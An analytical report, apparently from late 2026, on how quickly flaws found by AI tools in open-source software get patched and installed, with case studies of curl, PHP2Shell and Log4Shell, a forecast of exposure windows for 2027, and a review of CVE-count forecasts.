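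The table shows how far the share could rise if a forecaster adjusted for each of the first two problems separately, or counted only the reports that maintainers have answered.

| Reports counted | Number | Share patched |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,087 | 12% |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 | at most 17% |
| At least 90 days old (estimated from the average rate) | about 3,200 | at most 20% |
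| Checked by an outside firm | 1,862 | at most 34% |

The last three are upper limits because they assume that every known patch belongs to the reports in that row, yet none comes near half. Silent fixes could make up the difference only if they outnumbered known patches by about three to one, which seems unlikely because Anthropic is looking for them.

Anthropic wrote in May that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average. Like the medians for OSS-Fuzz, this figure can only cover patched bugs. If every report took two weeks, only about 300 would be open at any time, but fifteen times as many are open.

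Some of the improvement from 6% to 12% may also come from corrected counts. In its November update, Anthropic removed many reports that duplicated its other findings and some that it had withdrawn, which left three of its totals lower than in October. The May figures had no such correction, so the two shares are not strictly comparable. The corrected totals also understate how many reports maintainers had to read, since they could not recognise a duplicate without reading it.

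#### What counts as a vulnerability

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the Claude findings they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach in normal use.

curl's maintainers judged a batch themselves in November, after enrolling in OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service modelled on OSS-Fuzz. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, tells how an automated email arrived on 5 November announcing 45 vulnerabilities. The team's verdicts were:

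- 5 vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 ordinary bugs
- 3 that were not bugs at all
- 1 that was completely wrong, and whose suggested change would have created the very flaw it described

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real problems, close to the firms' 94.2%, but only 11% counted as vulnerabilities. curl had recently raised its own bar for "low", so a few of the 36 real problems that didn't count might have done so a year earlier. The firms' sample also leans towards severe findings, while Claude had rated 44 of curl's 45 as low. Still, a forecast about "vulnerabilities found by AI" needs to specify who decides what counts as a vulnerability, because the count can differ by a factor of eight.

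curl had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems by 18 November, less than two weeks after the email. That is much faster than the average project on the dashboard, and it took what Stenberg described as fierce work. The patches that came with the reports were sometimes almost right, but more often a person had to read the long explanation and write the fix. Stenberg found the flaws trivial enough to consider leaving the programme if later batches were similar. Yet the same scanner had found the serious memory error in September. A volunteer who leaves because of the 36 bugs may miss the next one like it.

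#### Severe flaws do better

The May figures suggest that maintainers patch serious flaws first, which makes a backlog less dangerous. They had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%. If those 75 are part of the 97 patches overall, they had patched only 22 of the other 1,066 reported flaws, or 2%.

The severe reports were also the most likely to have come through an outside firm, while 954 of the 1,066 less severe reports went out unchecked. Maintainers may therefore have been responding to a well-prepared report as much as to the severity of the vulnerability. Claude's own severity ratings would not have been enough to sort by. Of 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical, the reviewers confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical.

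### The critics

Responding to Anthropic's May update, Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* on 8 June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of giving details.

Anthropic attributed the low patch count to recent reports, fixes it had missed, and overloaded maintainers. Five months later, the first reason is much weaker because the reports from May are all well past 90 days, but maintainers are still overloaded. So Schneier's observation is more accurate as a description of maintainers than as a criticism of the data.

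Anthropic responded to the complaint about details with a ledger of 7,349 entries. For a flaw it can't yet describe, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full text of the finding. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the text, and readers can check it against the hash, which won't match if anyone has changed a word. The dates are weaker evidence because Anthropic takes them from its own records and notes that they can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. A hash also can't show that a secret finding is real, so for now readers have to rely on the outside firms.

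Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who counted how often attackers used AI-found flaws, went through the ledger about three weeks after its launch. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, made several more specific complaints:

- Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories, but the ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws and left out the one that Anthropic had described in its first Glasswing report.
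- Ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and 168 more would reach it within a month.
- Some patches were older than the reports that had supposedly led to them.
- There was no explanation of how anybody had arrived at the severity ratings.

Anthropic has since dealt with some of these problems. The missing flaw in the FreeBSD operating system now appears, and Anthropic's glossary defines a patched finding as one where the patch landed after the report. Anthropic also shows separate severity ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer, but it defines severity only as the assessor's view of the impact, so outsiders can't recalculate the ratings.

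It's harder to tell whether Anthropic is meeting its deadlines. It says the CVE records it hasn't listed either belong to findings whose disclosure period is still open or are waiting for the issuing body to publish them, but outsiders can't check this. If Anthropic followed the 90-day rule strictly, users could be worse off. At the average rate, about 3,200 of its reports were over 90 days old on 2 November, and at least 2,500 of those had no known patch. Even if only a tenth were vulnerabilities by curl's standard, publishing them all would give attackers 250 flaws with no known fix. Garrity is right to object to an unclear rule, but a clear one isn't much better if nobody can follow it safely.

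Garrity's main point was that Anthropic had taken roughly 60 days to report 1,596 of 23,019 candidates, so reporting all of them would take about 2.4 years. By November the pace had barely changed but there were many more candidates, and the same calculation for those still unreported gives 4.2 years. Both figures overstate the wait, as Garrity notes for the earlier one, because many candidates will turn out to be false or duplicates and won't need a report. Even so, reporting fell further behind the search over those six months.

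### Teams that fix their own code

Organisations with staff did much better with the same kind of findings. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model for Firefox 148. Companies using Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. That is about 100 a day, roughly thirty times the pace of the open-source projects on the dashboard.

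Anthropic's own explanation is that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. This has considerable merit, because a company that finds a flaw in its own program doesn't have to contact an outside maintainer, wait for an answer or agree on a publication date. It also doesn't have to work out which old versions other people still use, or write an advisory for them.

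Companies also choose when to scan. A security team with time for fifty findings can scan one program and leave the next until spring. Volunteers receive reports whenever someone else runs a model on their code, and the people running the models rarely know about each other. In the queue model, a company can adjust both a and c, while most volunteers control neither. Volunteers can crudely limit reports by closing the inbox, as curl did in July.

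The thirtyfold gap does not measure the effect of money, though. Anthropic has not said how many customers patched those 2,100 flaws, how many findings they left unpatched or how serious the flaws were. A thousand companies fixing two small flaws each would be much less impressive than twenty companies fixing a hundred each. We also have no total for Mozilla's 271, so we can't calculate a patched share to compare with the 12%. Patches per paid hour would be a fairer comparison, but neither Mozilla nor Anthropic's customers have published their hours. Curl might do well on that measure, since it had 22 flaws ready for one release with only a handful of people.

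### Whether the flow will slow

The backlog would matter less if AI tools were about to run out of bugs to find, as fuzzers largely did in OSS-Fuzz projects. In April Stenberg mentioned a suggestion that AI reports might level off within a few years, and he told the October audience that they would probably slow eventually.

curl is a good place to look for early signs, because so many tools have already been through it. Before the Mythos scan, three AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and Stenberg noted that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find. Newly reported flaws also tend to be less serious. Against that, the October wave came after all of those scans, and Stenberg expected no decline for at least several months. curl's developers also keep adding new code, and new mistakes with it.

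Most projects are nowhere near that stage. Stenberg warned in May that any project that has not yet scanned its code with AI will probably find a huge number of flaws when somebody does. A neglected library's first scan may therefore produce a load of reports similar to that of curl's worst month, with only one person to read them.

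## Measuring how long a fix takes to reach running systems

By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, but a patch protects a system only after someone installs it. Before then, it may pass through several organisations that have no contract with each other and no common timetable. The programming language PHP is a good example because most of the dates in this process are public.

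### From the release to the machine

PHP's maintainers support several versions at once because many sites can't move to the newest one without rewriting some of their own code. They backport security fixes, a practice CrowdStrike's *What is a Backport?* defines as applying a newer version's patch to an older version of the same software. On 21 October 2026 they released fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, in all four supported versions (8.2 to 8.5). Versions 8.1 and older receive no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Their users have to upgrade or rely on someone else to write one.

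Often a Linux distribution delivers the fix, usually by copying it into the version of the software it already ships. *PHP 30 July 2026 security releases* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists a fix for a database flaw, CVE-2026-17543. Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution to businesses, delivered that fix to its PHP 8.2 users 34 days later, on 2 September, in an update it rated "important" (Red Hat, *RHSA-2026:61903*, 2026).

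Fixes take longer to reach older versions. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:2470* (2026), an update for PHP 7.4 from 11 February 2026, covers several flaws with 2024 CVE numbers, so they had been catalogued more than 13 months earlier. But PHP's own maintainers had stopped supporting 7.4 in 2022, and most other users of that version did not get even a late fix.

Manufacturers add another delay. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria points out that PHP runs inside 12-year-old D-Link routers, Cisco appliances and network storage devices. Their owners normally can't update PHP separately and have to wait for the manufacturer to release an update, but it may have lost interest in the product years ago. Sanabria considers such devices low risk as long as strangers can't reach them over the network.

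The hosting company often controls PHP on an ordinary website. WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026) could therefore only urge site owners to act, although WordPress is one of the main reasons they run PHP. In *Firefighting PHP2Shell for Agencies at Scale*, Taylor (2026) describes web agencies with client sites on many hosts, which had to work out which sites still ran a vulnerable version and then chase the right hosting company. Taylor sells a tool for this job, but the problem is real.

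### How fast organisations install updates

Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations that Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026) announced a survey of more than 900 security leaders. Miggo's *80 percent of organizations that miss the 24 hour patch window* reports that 9% of organisations fix critical or high-severity flaws in running systems within 24 hours and 74% take one to seven days. The headline result is less useful because nine in ten organisations miss the 24-hour window, so the 80% is a share of nearly all organisations.

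Data from real systems looks much worse. Orca Security's *2026 State of Application Security Report* uses records from 1,079 organisations in the United States and Europe (Williams, *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps*, 2026). BriefGlance's *Orca Security Report Highlights Critical Gaps in AI and Cloud Security* reports that 77% of organisations leave high or critical flaws unpatched for over 90 days in their containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run).

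Both results could be true. The survey asked people how long they usually take, while Orca presumably counts an organisation if it has even one old flaw. If an organisation has 100 such flaws and a 98.5% chance of fixing each within 90 days, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78%. A forecast of the share of organisations still exposed will therefore be much higher than one for machines or flaws.

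Orca also found that 81% of organisations deploy components with known flaws. Some do so unknowingly. Plate (2025) compared two vulnerability databases on packages from Maven, the main registry for Java, and found that for 45% of flaws they disagreed about which components were affected. Working out the affected versions is mostly manual, and maintainers usually don't check versions they no longer support. When a flaw appeared in the web server Tomcat in 2023, nobody on the project checked the retired 8.0 series. Alert tools may therefore miss flaws in the oldest installations.

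Copied code is even harder to track. Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues studied one vulnerable pattern that developers had reused across many open-source projects. Fixing the original does not fix the copies, and no registry connects them.

Installing every update immediately also carries risk. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* reports that half of organisations use some third-party libraries within a day of release, which exposes them to undetected malicious versions. The stable releases of Debian and Fedora escaped the xz backdoor partly because they adopt new versions slowly. Delivering updates faster would also deliver backdoors like that one faster, unless somebody separates security fixes from other updates.

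| Step | Who controls the delay | Measured example |
|---|---|---|
| Older supported versions | Maintainers | Same day for four PHP versions, October 2026 |
| Linux distribution | Distributor | 34 days for one PHP 8.2 fix; more than 13 months for PHP 7.4 |
| Product that contains the code | Manufacturer | |
| Installed machine | Owner or hosting company | 1 to 7 days for 74% of organisations surveyed |

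### Survival curves

A survival curve, which medicine also uses to track patients, plots the share of machines that still lack the fix against the days since its release. The median is the day the curve crosses 50%. Two groups of machines can have the same median even though their curves differ widely afterward. In an invented example, both groups have a median of about 9 days. In the first group, the number of machines without the fix halves every 9 days. In the second, 30% of machines never update, and the number of others without the fix halves every 5 days.

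| Days after release | Unpatched, if all update eventually | Unpatched, if 30% never update |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 10% | 31% |
| 90 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 365 | 0% | 30% |

The median time to update is 9 days in both groups. The comparison becomes more misleading if a study measures only machines that did update, because the second group's median then drops to 5 days and that group looks faster. The medians for OSS-Fuzz repairs had the same defect. An attacker who scans the internet a year later will find unpatched machines only in the second group.

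Estimating the curve is complicated by machines that disappear between scans. Suppose a scanner watches 100 servers and 40 update on the first day. Then 20 of the 60 unpatched servers vanish from view, and 10 of the remaining 40 update on the second day. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies the shares of visible servers that stay unpatched each day, which gives 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% still unpatched. Counting the missing servers as patched would give 30%, and counting them as unpatched would give 50%.

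The estimator assumes that the missing servers behave like the visible ones. This is doubtful in an emergency, when careful owners may take a server offline because they haven't patched it yet.

### Log4Shell after four years

Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record what they are doing. In December 2021 they disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw that let strangers run commands on a server by getting it to record particular text. Attackers began exploiting it almost immediately. The maintainers published a fix at once, found it incomplete and released several more versions before the end of the month.

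Users were much slower to apply the fix, mainly because few had chosen Log4j. It came inside products, nested within layers of other libraries. The security company Tenable reported that 10% of the machines and other assets it checked were vulnerable in December 2021. By October 2022 this had fallen to 2.5%, but 72% of organisations still had at least one vulnerable asset.

More than four years after the disclosure, Orca Security still found 46.2% of organisations exposed. If its customers resembled Tenable's, the share of exposed organisations has been halving only about every five years. That estimate is rough because it compares two different samples, and I wouldn't extrapolate it far. In the same Orca data, 29.15% of organisations were vulnerable to React2Shell, a flaw in a popular web framework that became public only in December 2025. The older flaw still affects more organisations,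 so how widely the code had spread seems to matter more than how long people have had to remove it.

Tenable also found that the flaw returned on 29% of the vulnerable assets after their owners had fully removed it. This can happen when somebody restores a backup or creates a new server from an old template. A survival curve normally treats an update as permanent, so it would have missed these recurrences.

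### Fixed in the code but not in the release

Sometimes the delay starts before users have a fix to install. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca, describes what he calls backport gaps. A maintainer fixes a flaw in the main branch, the public copy of the code where development happens, but never copies the fix into the version people are running. Anyone can read the fix in the project's history, and it often includes the security advisory number, which made the most serious gaps the easiest to find.

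The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Copying the fix is manual work, because only they know which versions they still support, and small teams tend to spend their time on features. Some had created a label to trigger the copying automatically, but they forgot to apply it or it didn't work properly.

Nisimi now scans public projects continuously and says the results are "in the thousands". The interview gives no total to compare that number with and doesn't establish how many of the gaps are exploitable. Orca also sells security software. Even if only a small fraction of the gaps are real, they would matter, because the flaws are public, their fixes show how they work, and they aren't on anyone's list of updates to install.

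For the exposure window, U moves to the day the fix appears in the public code, and I has no date until somebody notices the omission. Counts of patched flaws, such as those from the MDASH pilot and Anthropic's dashboard, may include fixes that no release contains yet, so they can hide this problem.

### PHP2Shell

*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), from the non-profit PHP Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, gives an unusually candid account of the two flaws. In 2024 one of these developers was fixing a problem found by an external audit and noticed that running out of memory could make PHP corrupt its own memory. (The audit had covered only the most critical components for lack of money, according to heise's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*.) Someone suggested an attack might be possible, but nobody found one.

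The security team drafted several repairs, but each would have broken existing programs, made it easier to knock servers offline or forced changes on many third-party extensions. The team needed consensus but couldn't reach it, and work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and the lack of people. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

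AI-assisted audits ended the argument when the security firm Calif, examining PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Nobody had found a way in during the previous two years. The two teams used similar tools, and their matching reports are a clear case of rediscovery.

*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) gives the hours of the leak, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's statement about the first attack.

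| Date (2026, times in UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the memory flaw |
| 24 August and 18 September | Wiz, a security company, and then OpenAI report further ways to attack it |
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers circulate online with a wrong severity score |
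| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake, then deletes it |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |
| 23 October | A related flaw becomes public without a fix |
| 26 October | Researchers have confirmed successful attacks, but only on decoy servers |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws |

PHP released the fix 71 days after the first report, within the usual 90. After the leak, it still waited 23 hours because distributors were packaging the fix, and an immediate release would have left many users with no easy way to install it. The team had reserved the right to release earlier if details came out (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). Amazon saw several attack programs from about 02:00 on October 21, so the wait had a downside, but it was probably still the right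 decision.

Quintin's description of volunteers working in their free time is only partly accurate. According to the French report *La fondation à but non lucratif qui s'occupe de PHP*, the Foundation has one full-time employee, its executive director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 contributors who are mostly part-time. Several of them worked on the flaws full time from August, eventually through weekends. They had also published 15 CVE records since 1 July and handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or not reproducible. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), Daniel Scherzer, who had joined in September, published the final changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep.

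### Sites that updated and sites that went offline

The hosting company DreamHost had updated its entire network by 22 October. This is the best case for any fix, because one organisation can protect a huge number of sites whose owners may never have heard of the flaw. Other organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*), and Japanese banks went offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

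Some server operators put a filter in front of their servers to block requests that looked like the attack. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company's filter was working 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP's release and blocked 17 addresses before the CVE records existed.

The share of all sites that updated is harder to estimate. Censys scans the internet and charts hourly which PHP versions servers report. But as sonic0002 (2026) warns in *PHP2Shell*, a fully patched Ubuntu 24.04 server still reports version 8.3.6, because Ubuntu copies fixes into the old version. A scan that relies on this number would place the server thirty releases behind the fixed 8.3.36. The opposite error happens when somebody installs the new files but doesn't restart the server, which keeps running the old ones. Many servers were also already on outdated versions, according to Arghire (2026)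 in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

### Why no mass attack had come by 26 October

By 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 IP addresses in 70 countries, and 171 of those addresses were sending attack code. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the busiest hour came that morning. CrowdSec saw a steady 130 or so new addresses a day, which suggests that the same attackers were increasing their efforts.

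The flaws were difficult to exploit because an attack depends on several requests reaching the same part of the server in the right order, and on a busy site other visitors' requests get in between. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, but stressed that the set-up deliberately favoured attackers. The published attack programs didn't work reliably on ordinary servers. Calif and Trail of Bits had better ones, and Trail of Bits' chief executive said its version worked against standard configurations under load. There were few attacks partly because the two companies kept their programs private.

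Tsai's update of 13 November has worse news from the security company Dream, which found traces of a campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment connected to the US government. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with an operating system flaw, apparently with AI's help. Dream found the traces on 25 October, a day before the reassuring reports. This is one company's account and 25 servers is a tiny number, but anyone who settled a forecast on 26 October would have recorded no break-ins.

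The fix was also incomplete. PHP repaired it on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*), so owners who had updated on the first day needed to update again 29 days later. By then, the related flaw had been public for 27 days (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) had reported that there would be no emergency patch for what was apparently the same flaw.

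In a post-mortem dated 3 December, Irei asks whether the industry overreacted in what some people call "Black October". The small number of known victims doesn't show whether it did, because quick patching and site closures would have been enough to keep the number low, and so would the difficulty of exploiting the flaws.

### Which delays the maintainers could shorten

PHP's maintainers controlled the two years of indecision, the 71 days, and the 29 days that the incomplete fix lasted. They also prepared distributors, but they had no control over the PHP 7.4 servers, the routers or the hosting companies that didn't hurry to apply the fix.

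If they had released a complete fix on 10 October, DreamHost's customers would have had it a week before the first recorded attempt, and their exposure window would have been zero even if that attempt was a working attack. The earlier release would not have helped a server that nobody updates. Its window might have opened sooner, because attackers could have started studying the fix on 10 October.

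Maintainers have some indirect influence on how soon users install a fix. Fear of breaking something was the most common reason for delay in the Linux Foundation's survey of security practitioners. One of the rejected repairs from 2024 might have been ready much earlier, but if it had broken thousands of extensions, many owners would have put off installing it. PHP's two-year delay was partly an attempt to keep users from taking even longer to install the fix.

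## Forecasting the exposure window

A project's exposure window depends so heavily on who maintains it that a single forecast for all open-source software would fit hardly any project. This forecast covers three hypothetical projects through 2027. One has a paid security team, one has a few responsive volunteers, and one is still widely used but has no maintainer.

### The inputs

Every number in the table is an assumption. The brackets hold the range to test.

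| Assumed input | Paid security team | A few responsive maintainers | No active maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security reports a week | 10 (5–20) | 3 (1–7) | 0.25 (0.1–2) |
| Reports cleared a week | 15 (12–25) | 2 (1–4) | 0 |
| Days to write, test and release a fix | 14 | 30 | No release |
| Days from release until the median machine has the fix | 10 (2–60) | 30 (7–180) | No fix to install |
| Rate of rediscovery, per year | 0.5 (0.06–1.8) | 0.5 (0.06–1.8) | 0.5 (0.06–1.8) |

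Some of these figures are based on measurements from earlier sections. The volunteers clear two reports a week because they have 12 hours a week between them and each report takes 6, near the middle of curl's range of 1.5 to 12 hours. They take 30 days to produce a fix, about as long as curl took to fix its serious memory error in the autumn. The installation times are looser guesses, informed by Red Hat's 34 days for one PHP fix and by the survey in which most organisations claimed to need a week or less. The abandoned project receives reports at roughly the average rate in Anthropic's programme, 7.5 per project in about seven months. The rediscovery range comes from the two 2017 studies, and 0.5 is a compromise for flaws that AI can find.

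For simplicity, we assume throughout that maintainers start the year with an empty inbox and handle reports in the order they arrive, that finders keep a flaw secret until a fix exists, and that attackers can use a flaw on the day its fix comes out.

### A year later

The volunteers receive three reports a week and clear two, so 52 are waiting at the end of 2027. A report that arrives then waits 26 weeks, and the fix takes another 30 days, which puts the release 212 days after the report. By the race formula, there is a 25% chance that an attacker finds the flaw in that time. The average number of days an attacker has it before the release is

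W − (1 − e^(−rW)) / r

where W is the wait until the release and r the rediscovery rate, both measured in years. Here it comes to 28 days. Adding 30 days for installation gives an average window of 58 days on the median machine. Slower machines stay open far longer.

The paid team has about two open reports at any time, and its window averages 10 days, nearly all of it spent on installation. The abandoned project has 13 unread reports, and its window never closes. Its exposure can at best be measured over the first year after a friendly finder reports a flaw, during which an attacker knows about the flaw for an average of 78 days.

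The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Input changed | Paid team: window in days | Volunteers: window in days | No maintainer: days exposed in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 58 | 78 |
| Reports a week, low to high | 10 to 22 | 31 to 441 | 78 |
| Reports cleared a week, high to low | 10 | 31 to 316 | |
| Rediscovery rate, low to high | 10 to 11 | 34 to 111 | 11 to 196 |
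| Installation time, low to high | 2 to 60 | 35 to 208 | |
| Finder publishes after 90 days, fixed or not | 10 | 157 | 280 |

For the paid team, installation time matters most, and faster repair would barely change the forecast. The finder's decision to publish the vulnerability matters most for the abandoned project.

The exposure window for a volunteer-run project depends mainly on whether reports arrive faster than the volunteers can clear them. At one report a week the window is 31 days, and at seven a week it is more than a year. The central figure of 58 days is of limited use because a real project's window will probably be much shorter or much longer. For a forecaster who can find out only one thing about a small project, the most useful fact is whether its queue is growing. Reliably sorting reports by severity would cut the window for serious ones to about 31 days, even with 52 others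 waiting.

### Three versions of 2027

The three scenarios use assumed changes in workload, report volume and rediscovery rate. In the first, maintainers widely accept automated patches, and outside teams check the findings before sending them, as Microsoft and GitHub did in the MDASH pilot. This halves the work per report to 3 hours. In the second, reports keep outpacing repair, and the number arriving each week doubles over the year. In the third, open-weight models match the models that only approved users can run today, and the rediscovery rate rises to 3 a year, which gives an attacker a 22% chance of finding a given flaw in any month.

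| Scenario at the end of 2027 | Paid team: window in days | Volunteers: window in days | Volunteers: backlog | No maintainer: days exposed in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 10 | 58 | 52 | 78 |
| Automated patches widely accepted | 10 | 31 | 3 | 78 |
| Reports keep outpacing repair | 11 | 161 | 130 | 78 |
| Open-weight models catch up | 11 | 142 | 52 | 249 |

Automated patches don't help the abandoned project, because nobody is there to accept them. They would help the volunteers a great deal, but the assumption that they would halve the work is optimistic. At the 59% success rate that Shen and colleagues measured, a patch saved about a quarter of the time spent writing fixes. At curl, most of the time is spent deciding whether there is anything to fix. Maintainers may also limit what they accept. In October, Stenberg described a steep rise in proposed changes made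 with AI, some from people who seemed not to understand their own contributions. Curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time. If easier patching also doubled the number of reports, the volunteers' window would be back at 58 days.

The second scenario, the simplest, assumes that Anthropic's programme keeps its May-to-November pace of 21 reports and 3 patches a day. At the end of 2027, it would have about 12,000 unpatched reports, up from 4,458, and maintainers would have patched 14% of all reports.

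The third scenario has a rough date. Open-weight models seem to trail restricted ones by four to twelve months, so open equivalents of the restricted models of December 2026 should appear between April and December 2027.

The scenarios can happen together. If automated patches halved the work and open-weight models caught up, the volunteers' window would be 35 days, because a flaw that is fixed within five weeks gives even a well-equipped attacker little time. Rough odds that seem reasonable for a typical volunteer project by the end of 2027 are 85% for the open-weight scenario, 65% for reports outpacing repair and 20% for automated patches. The odds for automated patches are low mainly because Microsoft needed seven researchers to serve six projects.

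### Whether the flaws will run out

This exposure might be temporary. A program contains a finite number of flaws, and if defenders remove them faster than anyone adds new ones, attackers will eventually find too few to make searching worthwhile. deSouza made the industry's version of this argument in April, predicting that developers will build AI checks into their daily work and code will become harder to exploit than ever, but that the transition brings "a critical window of risk".

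*Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a precedent from Talos, Cisco's threat research group. Format string flaws, a type of mistake in how programs print text, emerged as a new class in 2000. Discoveries rose until 2005 and then fell. Talos expects AI's findings to rise and fall in the same way, because the models have so far found only known types of flaw in decades of old code. If these findings also peak five years after their first big wave in 2026, the peak would come in 2031, though it could come sooner because AI works through old code much faster than people did.

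Researchers were debating whether finding flaws depletes the supply long before AI. In 2005, Rescorla examined four operating systems and found no clear fall in the rate at which people reported flaws. *Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, studied 7.5 years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually focused on security. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% predated the first version studied, and reports of these old flaws did decline. But the median old flaw lasted at least 2.6 years. Even if the stock halves every 2.6 years, only about 23% of it disappears in a year. The true stock may shrink more slowly, since nobody can count the flaws that remain unfound.

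curl provides the best 2026 test.

| Date in 2026 | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | 1 vulnerability |
| June | Many finders | 18 CVE records in one release, then a record |
| 24 August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | Nothing new |
| 25 August | Aisle | 29 reports, of which 6 became CVE records |
| September | Anthropic | 1 serious memory error |
| 5 November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 5 minor vulnerabilities |

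The June figure comes from AISLE (2026) and the August figures from Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Both sources are AISLE's own accounts, but Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, confirms that the company's engineers found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other person or group has found.

By 24 August, two finders had stopped turning up flaws in curl, but a different tool found more within a day. A forecaster relying on the first two could have wrongly concluded that AI had found all of curl's flaws. The flaws being found do seem to be getting less severe, since OSS Scanner's November batch was almost entirely minor. OSS-Fuzz's discovery rate followed a similar pattern, dropping sharply at first and then settling above zero.

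Ecologists use a method for counting fish that can also estimate how many software flaws remain undiscovered. Two tools search the same code independently. If one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the second tool found half of the first tool's flaws. It therefore probably found half of all the flaws, so the total is about 100. The two tools found 70 different flaws between them, which leaves about 30. The method fails if the tools look in the same places, because their lists will be nearly identical and the estimate of what's left will be close to zero, even if a third tool could find many more.

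New code also adds flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a library has 100 flaws, that defenders find and fix half of them each year, and that programmers then add 20 more. After one year 70 remain, after two years 55, and the number levels off at 40. Murphy and Stone point out that new features, suppliers' changes and even security fixes can all introduce mistakes. PHP needed a second fix for PHP2Shell within a month of the first.

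The stock of flaws shrinks only when someone repairs one, as in the earlier model with a limit on repairs. The finite-stock argument will therefore probably hold for well-staffed projects with stable code, perhaps within a few years. But in 2027 the finite stock is little help to the volunteers and no help to the abandoned project.

### The forecast that the year outran

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, forecasts the number of CVE records each year. In February 2026, its median forecast for the year was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to its announcement in DRJ (2026), a disaster recovery trade journal. FIRST added that 70,000 to 100,000 was entirely possible.

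By the morning of 14 November, the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 CVEs, according to KIberblick's German report *100.000 CVEs* (2026). VulnCheck's count had passed 100,000 the day before. The median forecast was already too low by more than a third, with seven weeks left in the year.

The year's total will probably end above the interval. Monthly counts add up to about 56,000 by the end of August, so roughly 42,000 were added in the 74 days between then and CVE.ICU's count, or about 560 a day. At that pace the total passes the interval's upper end of 117,673 around 19 December and reaches about 125,000 by New Year. This estimate combines totals from several counters that differ by a few per cent, but the total would still end above the interval if the pace dropped by a quarter.

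FIRST had a good record before this, reporting a yearly error of 7.48% for 2025. Computer Weekly put that year's total at 49,972, which only just reached the top of FIRST's interval on 31 December. FIRST then changed its method to allow asymmetric intervals, and the top of the new interval was nearly four times the bottom. Even that interval may prove too narrow, which is a risk for any forecast based on the years before a sudden change.

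Forecasts revised in the middle of the year did no better. Vulnerability researcher Jerry Gamblin retrained a forecasting model on data up to April and projected 65,632 CVEs for the year (Gamblin, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, 2026). In June, FIRST raised its own forecast to about 66,000 (Salivio, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, 2026). The year's total passed that number in September. The monthly counts in SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) show how quickly Gamblin's projection fell behind.

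| Month in 2026 | Gamblin's projection from early May | SOCRadar's count |
|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,937 |
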